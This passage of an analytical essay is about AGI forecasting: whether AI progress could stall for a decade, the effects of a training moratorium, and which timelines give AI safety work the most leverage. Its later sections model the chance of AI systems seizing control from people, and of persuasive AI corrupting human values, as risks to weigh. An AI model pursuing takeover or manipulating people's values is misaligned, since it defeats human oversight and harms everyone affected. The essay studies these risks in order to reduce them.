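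Nuclear power may be the closest precedent for a long stall in a valuable technology. The American regulator approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Safety rules, public opposition, rising costs and weak demand for electricity made reactors unattractive to build, without any treaty or ban. AI earns its developers too much for a similar stall to happen soon, but a serious accident followed by expensive rules could hold it back for longer than a moratorium that governments have to keep renewing.

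### What happens when a halt ends

A ban on training frontier models would not necessarily stop chip production or research. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but their laboratories kept designing them. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it exploded the largest bomb in history within two months. Countries carried out more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year.

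AI could jump in the same way after a three-year halt. Developers would normally have gained 3.4 factors of ten of effective compute in that time, as in the example of three years without new chips. In this example, the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5x a year during the halt. When the halt ends, companies use the same share of their chips for training as before, and the old growth rates return. The lasting delay is again the shortfall in effective compute divided by the normal growth of 1.13 factors of ten a year.

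| What continues during the halt | Gain waiting at the end (factors of ten) | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production, and algorithms improving 3x a year | 2.6 | 0.7 years |
| Chip production, and slower progress on algorithms without large experiments | 1.8 | 1.4 years |
| Chip production only | 1.2 | 1.9 years |
| Neither | 0 | 3 years |

In the first case, companies can train a model with about 420 times the effective compute of their last one as soon as the halt ends. They would make over two years of normal progress in the months it takes to train one model. If AGI required that much more effective compute when the halt began, the first new model could reach it. Researchers would have had three more years to prepare, but no series of slightly better models to test their methods on.

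The top row probably understates what a halt achieves, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them. But AI systems could still work on algorithms during a halt unless the rules prevented it, which could make the jump larger. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress on algorithms too. They add that almost every way of slowing AI stores up some progress, which is harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Governments could also reduce the jump by raising the limits gradually.

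### The case against a moratorium

The most obvious drawback of a halt is the loss of benefits AI would have brought in the meantime. Amodei, who started out as a biologist, entered AI because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments. IFP also lists faster economic growth and new technologies among the benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a three-year delay that was never made up would mean about 18 million more deaths. People could keep using existing models during a halt, but they would miss the benefits that only better models could bring.

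Eighteen million people are about 0.2% of the world's population. Supporters can therefore argue that a halt would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Christiano and the AI Futures Project think the danger is far greater than that, so for them the forgone benefits are not a decisive objection to a halt.

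Opponents therefore gain more by arguing that a halt would not reduce the danger, or would increase it. A halt binds only the developers who obey it, so the most careful may stop while secretive or careless ones catch up. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and expects AI built by careful developers to be among the best defences against AI built by others. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that halting AI and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, though he expects governments to try some form of pacing.

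A halt also needs a way to end. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, says that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe, or is likely to find out soon. Leaders might then extend the halt indefinitely, or abandon it because voters and companies had lost patience. Opponents of a halt can't easily use this argument, though, because it also implies that nobody has strong evidence that continuing is safe.

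The objection that a moratorium would concentrate power is harder to answer. An authority that can stop AI development everywhere must know what every large data centre is running and be able to shut any of them down. Sastry and Heim warn that badly designed controls on compute could invade privacy and concentrate power. Governments would be tempted to exempt their own military projects, which could leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few officials. Without a moratorium, a few companies might hold that power, but they would at least have competitors. Stricter inspections would make secret projects and sudden jumps less likely, but would also give the inspectors more power to abuse.

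## How likely is a long stall?

A treaty could keep AI short of AGI for ten years no matter how close the technology was, but a chip shortage or a war could do so only if AGI was already a long way off. The chance of a stall therefore depends first on when AGI would arrive if nobody intervened, and forecasters' central estimates of that date differ by more than twenty years.

### Four ways to put a date on AGI

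Some forecasters extend a trend. They pick a measurement such as the time horizon, guess what level would amount to the milestone, and project when the trend will reach it. Others build compute models, such as the one in Cotra's report on biological anchors, to estimate how much compute AGI would take and when developers will have it. Some survey AI researchers for a date or a probability. Anyone can make a forecast on platforms such as Metaculus, which combine the forecasts and score their accuracy.

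*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) has the most recent expert figures, from April and May 2026. The institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The table adds dates from Sarma and colleagues and Lifland and colleagues.

| Method | Forecast made | Milestone | Central date |
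|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation (AI Futures Project) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Compute model (Cotra's original) | 2020 | AI that transforms the economy | About 2050 |
| Compute model with newer trends | 2025 | The same | About 2030 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2047 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
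| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | Passing the site's tests for AGI | About 2033 |

The panel's date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which makes AGI look nearer than the panel's full forecast implies. The median expert thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive this century and, if it does, 25% likely to arrive by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and so about an 80% chance of a long stall.

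Part of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project comes from the panel's strict definition. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and beats nine in ten professionals at almost all the tasks in every desk job. But the project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and that target is almost as demanding, so most of the disagreement must be about AI itself.

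Surveys of researchers give precise dates, but those dates can change a lot from one survey to the next. The survey with the 2047 median came only a year after a similar one with a median of 2060. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the Metaculus forecast for AGI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. By early 2026 the forecast was about 2033, so after some three years of fast progress, forecasters still expected AGI to be about seven years away. This may be because the site's tests include robotic skills, such as assembling a car from instructions, and robots have improved more slowly than language models.

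### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project explains its reasons when it changes its forecast dates. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI automating coding and then becoming superintelligent, both in 2027. Its writers considered this the most likely single scenario, but their median dates were later.

By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. They had concluded that AI was speeding up research less than the AI 2027 scenario assumed, and they expected growth in compute and staff to slow. The following month, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on a test of fixing real software bugs would reach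 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. At that 65% pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

In April the dates moved earlier again, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cite new models whose time horizons stayed on the fast trend, and a revised version of METR's test that showed faster growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so his impression of one model accounts for roughly a third of the year and a half by which his date moved.

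METR's report on Anthropic caused November's change. Lifland and colleagues read it as showing that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. Their new date of 2027 assumes no deliberate slowdown and is for the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder.

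They used several methods, most of which give a date in 2027. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. The project's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives February 2027.

These routes all rely on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic, so they are not independent evidence. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was mostly catching up with OpenAI, several of the dates would move later. The full model's February date is especially doubtful because it comes from the few runs that the modellers had thought very unlikely, and they don't yet know which of their assumptions was wrong.

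### Whose forecasts have been too slow?

Over the 18 months to October 2026, AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who assumed that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

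Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

The worst forecast was about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list of seven famous problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November. Researchers whose median forecast was about 28 years too late for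 their own field's progress in mathematics may be no better at predicting when AGI will arrive.

The errors go back further than Todd's 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. People underestimated AI progress there too, and superforecasters underestimated it most.

Still, these misses are weaker evidence for early AGI than their number suggests. When AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of math scores, coding scores and revenue all miss together, so a dozen misses may amount to only two or three independent ones. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, which is relevant to whether AI development will stall.

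Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting powerful AI soon. Their median forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close, though they underestimated revenue by half. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, which is a reason to doubt that short-term accuracy can help us choose between long-term forecasts. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores accurately and still think, as Erdil does, that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

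### The long record of predicting AGI too early

Over longer periods, forecasts have instead overestimated progress. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a general law of accelerating progress. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace this idea from Adams to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. They argue that people who disagree about AGI mostly disagree about how history works, including how long an exponential trend can last, and that technical expertise does little to settle this.

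Recent predictions have failed too. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) is a small website's tally that had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest claims, which are likely to be the rashest. It also counts predictions that come true late as failures. For example, it counts Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a miss, though Claude was later writing 80% of Anthropic's code.

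How much should seventy years of failure count? Suppose a forecaster knew only that researchers had tried to build AGI every year since 1956 and failed. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for an event that has never happened, gives

chance of success in the next *m* years = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

after *n* years of failure. With *n* = 70 and *m* = 10 the chance is 12%, which would make a ten-year stall very likely. But the rule treats 1966 and 2026 as equally good attempts, although developers now have vastly more compute. The old failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of a date. They say much less about whether systems that now prove famous theorems will fall short for another decade.

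### Multiplying ten steps to get under 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, made one of the most confident cases for a long wait. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time. They list ten conditions that must all be met and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have been met.

| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% |
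| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A depression does not derail it | 95% |

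"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps and gets 0.4%. The arithmetic is right, but few people use "AGI" to mean what the paper estimates, which is AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, as cheaply as people, everywhere. An AGI that did only intellectual work would need no robots, and a single expensive system would still count as AGI. Without the steps on cost, robots and mass production, the paper's figures give about 9%. This is only a rough estimate, because each probability was conditional on the earlier steps.

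Multiplying the probabilities of many steps misleads in other ways too. People rarely call a step 95% likely when they can imagine it failing, and these underestimates compound. Ten steps at 95% each have a 60% chance of all succeeding, but someone who lowers each to 80% gets 11%. The method also gives too low an estimate when the steps are not all necessary, because it leaves out other routes to the same result.

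The subtlest mistake is to estimate the probability of a later step without considering what success at the earlier steps would have taught us. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this, for instance by assuming that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours. Their 16% for the cost step still looks too low. That estimate starts from a guess that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Erdil's figure. If researchers had invented an AGI that learned faster than people, they would probably have done it on affordable chips, which would be strong evidence that AGI needs far less compute than the guess implies.

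The method works when every step is needed and each estimate is the one the forecaster would give after seeing the earlier steps succeed. The last five rows come closest to meeting those conditions. Together they imply a 62% chance that something derails AGI until after 2043, which seems too high because most derailments would only delay it. A war that cut off chips for three years would set developers back by roughly two years, which would push AGI past 2043 only if it had been due in the early 2040s.

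### An illustrative update

Forecasters who disagree about AGI can still agree on how much a piece of evidence should change their estimates. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI is far harder than the trends suggest. Suppose she also thinks the recent acceleration is four times as likely if this is false as if it is true. The odds that AGI is far harder then fall from 1:4 to 1:16, a probability of about 6%.

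If 2032 ends without AGI, the forecaster should update again. They had given that outcome a 95% chance if AGI is far harder and a 15% chance otherwise, so the odds that AGI is far harder rise by a factor of 95 ÷ 15, or 6.3, to about 0.4 to 1. That is a probability of 28%, which is higher than where it began. Someone who dismissed a stall in 2026 should therefore take the possibility seriously again in 2033.

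| Starting chance that AGI is far harder | After the acceleration | After 2032 passes without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 28% |
| 50% | 20% | 61% |
| 80% | 50% | 86% |

The factor of four is the easiest part to dispute. The speed of progress is poor evidence of how close AGI is, as the speedboat essay argued, and a sceptic such as Naam might say that acceleration on benchmarks is only one and a half times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Starting from 20%, the probability of a long stall would then fall only to 14%, and a quiet 2032 would raise it to 51%.

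The second step also depends on why AGI failed to arrive. If a treaty had stopped frontier training in 2028, nobody would expect AGI by 2032, whether or not it was hard to build. Its absence would therefore not be evidence that it was hard, and the probability should stay at about 6% rather than rise to 28%.

### A stall from any cause

A stall is more likely than AGI being extremely hard to build, because progress could stall even if AGI isn't especially hard. In the illustration, the forecaster who gives extreme difficulty a 6% chance should put the chance of no AGI by the end of 2032 at about 20%. In nearly three-quarters of those cases, the cause would be something else, such as a pause, a war or ordinary bad luck with research.

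Most such delays would be shorter than ten years. If governments or companies had a 10% chance of imposing a halt that lasted a decade, the chance of a long stall would be

0.06 + (0.94 × 0.10) = 15%,

assuming that AGI being far harder always produces one. A forecaster who began at 50%, and so now stands at 20%, would get 28%.

A war or a chip shortage alone adds little to these figures, but several delays together could cause a long stall even if AGI is not far harder to build than expected. If AGI needs a million times more effective compute, a slowdown after four years would put it nearly eight years away. Losing Taiwan's chips for three years could add roughly two years, and a short moratorium could push the total past ten years.

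A 15% to 30% chance of a long stall seems reasonable, well below what the expert panel's answers imply. The panel has underestimated the pace of progress on questions that have since been resolved. Its median expert expected the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

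The 10% for an imposed halt is little more than a guess. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reports that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, came true, including chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves, but most of the political and geopolitical ones did not. AI forecasters may eventually help. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well they answer conditional ones, such as when AGI would arrive if governments imposed a pause.

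## In which timelines does safety work achieve most?

A 15% to 30% chance of a long stall doesn't settle how much anyone should prepare for one. People planning safety work also need to know its leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one. Roughly,

priority of a timeline = probability × leverage,

so an unlikely timeline can deserve most of the effort if work achieves far more there than elsewhere. Forecasters argue constantly about the probabilities. Few people have tried to estimate leverage, and they disagree about whether short or long timelines have more of it.

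### Automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045

The most detailed attempt to answer this question is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society might handle very capable AI. The note compares three worlds, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

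If general intelligence arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies probably builds it first. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, is fast because it needs only better software. No treaty restricts AI, and safety funders are rich but can't spend most of their money in time. If general intelligence arrives in 2035, China may be ahead, especially if it makes its own chips, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. In the 2045 scenario, which a long stall most resembles, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower, which could give people a long time to use human-level AI for safety work.

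Safety work can do good by making an AI takeover less likely, meaning one in which AI systems seize control from people. It can also improve what happens if there is no takeover, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup. If *P* is the chance of avoiding a takeover, *V* is the value of the future that follows, and a takeover counts as zero, then

gain = (rise in *P* × *V*) + (new *P* × rise in *V*).

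Preventing an AI takeover is therefore worth more in a world that would otherwise go well. Other improvements to the future would be lost if AI took over, so they are worth more in a world where takeover is unlikely.

### Why the note values the future most in 2035

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated *V* by multiplying the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure over about a century, assuming no takeover. They also assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a near-best future.

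| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
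| Product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

Reflection might fail because people commit to their values too early, or because persuasive AI corrupts those values. Bargaining would fail if groups with different values could not strike deals that suit them all.

Taylor concludes that the future is worth 30% to 50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and 55% to 90% more than on the 2045 one. The 90% should be about 75%, because her figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 printed in the note.

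Taylor's reasoning about power shows why the middle date might be best. In the 2027 world, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive lead over everyone else and a 22% risk of a coup if it has that lead, which adds 19 percentage points of risk. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead and a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it has it, which adds 5 points. By 2045, the American contribution falls to about 2 points, because the lead is less likely and the country is better prepared, but China's grows to 25.

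The note names concentrated power as the main problem with short timelines and authoritarian influence as the main problem with long ones. Yet most of the gap between dates comes from the rows on values and reflection, where Taylor calls her numbers "illegible guesses" and MacAskill says he is especially unsure about reflection. Taylor attributes the worse 2045 future mostly to reflection, while MacAskill attributes it to values. His figure for reflection hardly falls, partly because a state that controls information might shield its people from dangerously persuasive ideas.

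The two people reached the same ranking for different reasons, so their agreement supports it less than it seems to. They also admit that the shortest timeline might have ranked first if they had made the estimates on another day. The ranking is therefore weak evidence, but they are right that *V* belongs in the calculation.

### Why researchers and funders get different answers

By these estimates, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points on that timeline. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy staff who can start immediately plausibly meet that condition. In the 2027 world, skilled people are in short supply, and there is no time to train more.

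Funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, but over a decade they could build organisations gradually. A slow takeoff would also let them hire as many AI researchers as they could pay for. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders who want to prevent a takeover to focus on timelines closer to 2035.

They tentatively advise people who want to improve the future after AI arrives to focus on a 2045 timeline, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on that timeline. They are unsure whether the future would be easier to improve. People would understand the problems better by then, but safety researchers now have colleagues inside the leading companies and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

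Much of this depends on takeoff being slower on longer timelines. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, expected the reverse, because hardware would pile up during a long wait and make a new insight more likely to set off the final advance. Each view could be right for a different kind of stall. If AI is slow to arrive because every improvement is hard, takeoff should be slow too. If progress stalled because one idea was missing, or because a moratorium stopped training while factories kept making chips, takeoff could be very fast.

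If a stall ends with a new kind of AI, safety researchers might also lose an advantage. Today's models learn from human text, which may make it easier to train them to act on human values. A system trained mainly to win games might be much harder to align.

### An illustrative comparison

Suppose a researcher estimates, for each of three timelines, how much they could reduce takeover risk and how valuable the future would be. These numbers are invented, but the relative values are close to Taylor's. The scores use two sets of probabilities for the timelines.

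| Timeline | Risk reduction (points) | Relative value of the future | Leverage | Score at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score at 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 2035 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 2045 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Leverage is nearly equal in the 2027 and 2035 timelines, so the more likely one scores higher. The 2045 timeline would have to be almost five times as likely as the 2027 one to match its score. Even if the pessimistic 0.4 were replaced and the researcher could remove 1.5 points of risk in 2045 as well, that timeline would score only 0.24 under the first set of probabilities.

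A funder could get a different answer from the same probabilities. If money reduced risk by just 0.8 points in 2027, because there was no time to spend it, the first set would give 0.40 for 2027 and 0.42 for 2035.

### Neglect and predictability

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists the main arguments on each side and finds those for short timelines a bit stronger. His rule of thumb is to plan for the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. In the table, that date is 2027 under the first set of probabilities and 2035 under the second, so his rule leads to the same top choices as the table.

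One of his arguments is neglectedness. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them matters more. If every doubling of total effort brings the same benefit, an extra worker's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of AI safety's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If the safety field grew by 25% a year, it would be six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and an extra worker would achieve a sixth as much.

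That calculation overstates the case when a person's own skills or savings are growing. If each doubling of total effort brings the same benefit, a person's impact depends on their share of the total, so someone who becomes six times as productive by 2035 would have as much impact then as now. A stall could also shrink the field. One answer to Kokotajlo's question suggested that after an AI winter people might dismiss safety researchers as doomsayers, and the problem would be neglected again. On neglect alone, extra work would then achieve more in very short and very long timelines than in those in between.

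Short timelines are also easier to plan for, because the companies, methods and politicians that matter will probably be today's. But even near-term predictions are unreliable. In the 2020 discussion, Kokotajlo estimated who would build transformative AI if someone did so within seven years. He gave OpenAI 40%, DeepMind 20% and everyone else 40%, at a time when Anthropic did not yet exist.

### Is it easier to switch from a short plan to a long one?

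Delaney's option-value argument is that someone who plans for early AGI and is wrong still has time to change course, unlike someone who plans for late AGI and is wrong.

Work on late timelines can often wait, too. Imagine 500 safety researchers who think AGI is equally likely to arrive in exactly 10 or 20 years. If it hasn't arrived after 10 years, all of them will spend the second decade preparing for the later date. To spend equal hours on each date, all 500 would have to spend the first decade preparing for the earlier one.

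Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, tested how much a funder would gain by correcting a mistaken timeline. If safety was moderately difficult, a funder who was wrongly confident in a medium timeline (median 2039) gained 40% by correcting the mistake, compared with only 20% for one who was wrongly confident in a short timeline (median 2027). This difference supports the option-value argument.

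When Cook assumed that safety was hard, though, the largest gains came from correcting people who were wrongly confident in short timelines and had spent early, when saving would have paid off later. So the argument is weaker for money than for attention, since a funder can't redirect money it has already spent. The results also depend on Cook's guesses about returns to spending. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short timeline hardly changed the best plan, which is reassuring for anyone who can't decide between nearby forecasts.

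### Betting on the worlds where success is possible

One argument Delaney lists is that people who think catastrophe is unlikely should focus on short timelines, because most of the remaining danger lies there. The other is that people who think catastrophe is very likely should focus on long timelines, because there is still a chance of success in those.

Both follow from the idea that the chance of success rises with effort along an S-shaped curve, so extra effort achieves little when success is very unlikely or nearly certain, and most in between. The table shows, for two invented forecasters, the effect of work that raises the *odds* of success by a tenth.

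| Forecaster | Chance of success, 2027 | Chance of success, 2045 | Gain in 2027 | Gain in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2% | 30% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Optimist | 70% | 97% | 2.0 points | 0.3 points |

Under the pessimist's assumptions, the same work does ten times as much good in 2045 as in 2027, while under the optimist's it does about seven times as much good in 2027 as in 2045. Two people should therefore check whether they disagree about risk before they argue about leverage.

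The pessimist's bet on long timelines can easily go wrong, because the short timelines may be much more likely. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a funder who buys research and influence over AI developers. The funder's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. The model only occasionally recommended saving for late AGI when AGI was likely to come early. It did so when

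- success was unlikely now but would become much likelier after a few decades of preparation;
- other catastrophes were unlikely to intervene;
- influence over developers either stayed affordable or mattered little.

A stall that ruined the field's access to developers would fail the last of these conditions.

Catastrophes before AGI also lower the expected value of safety work in late timelines, because they can make earlier work useless. Cook and Corlouer's standard discount is 2% a year, which removes about 30% of the value over the 18 years from 2027 to 2045. Taylor and MacAskill subtract only two or three percentage points for catastrophes over the same period. The difference is partly because Cook and Corlouer's discount includes other ways for work to lose its value, but this gap is large enough to change which timeline looks best.

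### Work that has to start early

Some work can't wait until a long timeline is certain. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, explains which work should come early.

His reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. A researcher might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safe, then learn that the danger lay elsewhere or that someone else would have solved the problem anyway. If she had waited, she would have known more about what to work on. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

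Other work is worth more the earlier it happens, including learning skills, recruiting people who will recruit others, and finding out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction. Ord thought an early hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours of later work, and that labour spent on growth or on choosing a direction could be worth ten times as much as usual. He thought early technical research could still be useful, mainly by showing whether a risk was real or by making the field respectable.

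Those guesses assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey with median estimates of 2040 among all respondents and 2050 among leading AI researchers. Nearsightedness now matters much less for someone who expects AGI in 2028, because researchers can experiment on the systems that AGI will probably develop from. Nearsightedness would matter again if a stall were certain, especially if an unfamiliar design was likely to end the stall.

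Ord was least sure about work that must happen in sequence, just as builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth floor before its ninth. The business examples he knew of suggested that such work needed a head start of at most a couple of years. International agreements and new research fields may need longer.

AI systems that do research might shorten some of these sequences. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues for starting long research programmes even if AGI is near, because AI systems might take them up within a few years. As one commenter points out, preparing a programme for AI to continue implies somewhat different priorities from planning to finish it ourselves. The argument also applies only to research that people can trust AI to continue, and that condition is hard to meet when the research is about AI safety.

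### Ord's case for broad timelines, and Greenblatt's reply

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Ord argues that experts disagree so much, and give such wide ranges themselves, that nobody should plan around a single date. His median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that double the rate of scientific and technological progress.

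Ord wants governments to prepare more for early AI. Safety researchers already prepare for it, and he worries that some have moved from preparing in case AI arrives early to relying on it arriving early. By 2035 there will have been at least two more American presidential elections, and the leading AI companies may be different. He therefore advises people to be warier of plans that depend on today's politics, and less willing to compromise their values to please the people who now run governments and companies.

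Ord uses his own books as an example. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, which reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, he allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but thinks it could still be the best choice if it would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternatives. He suspects that people avoid such projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived first, but that feeling is a poor guide to a project's expected value.

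Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agrees that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. *Timelines to what?*, an essay in the newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts his forecast at roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. In 2026, he wrote for Redwood Research that he had nearly doubled his probability for the end of 2028, from about 15%. Greenblatt considers short timelines more neglected, more dangerous and easier to target, and he thinks concrete, near-term problems help people reason well. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to be fairly useful if timelines turn out to be long, and more useful than work aimed at long timelines would be if they turn out to be short.

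The dispute is narrower than it sounds. Suppose a quick project helps the same amount whenever AI arrives, while a five-year project helps only if AI arrives after those five years. To be the better choice, the five-year project must achieve more than the quick one when it does finish in time, and the table shows how many times as much.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Equal leverage on all timelines | Three times the leverage if AI arrives first |
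|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.75x |
| 50% | 2x | 4x |
| 80% | 5x | 13x |

With Ord's one-in-five chance and the higher leverage for short timelines, the slow project has to be 1.75 times as good. With Greenblatt's 50%, which is for a milestone somewhat easier to reach than Ord's, it has to be four times as good. A project ten times as good meets both thresholds, so Ord and Greenblatt should disagree mainly about projects that are two to four times as good. At 80%, which is closer to what people with the shortest timelines now believe, even a tenfold advantage isn't enough if short timelines have the extra leverage.

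Greenblatt's claim that short-timeline work carries over to later timelines could decide many close cases. Under the second set of probabilities in the illustrative comparison, the 2035 timeline beat the 2027 one by 0.70 to 0.38. Suppose work aimed at 2027 is half as useful on the later timelines as work designed for them, while work aimed at 2035 is a tenth as useful in 2027 and half as useful in 2045. Adding up what each achieves on all three timelines then gives 0.77 for work aimed at 2027 and 0.78 for work aimed at 2035, which nearly eliminates 2035's lead.

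But work aimed at short timelines can also do harm if timelines turn out to be long. AI companies have used the claim that AGI is near to justify building it themselves, which may leave everyone worse off if AGI is further away than they thought. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small. He has more sympathy for the objection that much of the field should work on improving the future after AI arrives, where work may achieve more if timelines are long, but he doesn't currently accept it.

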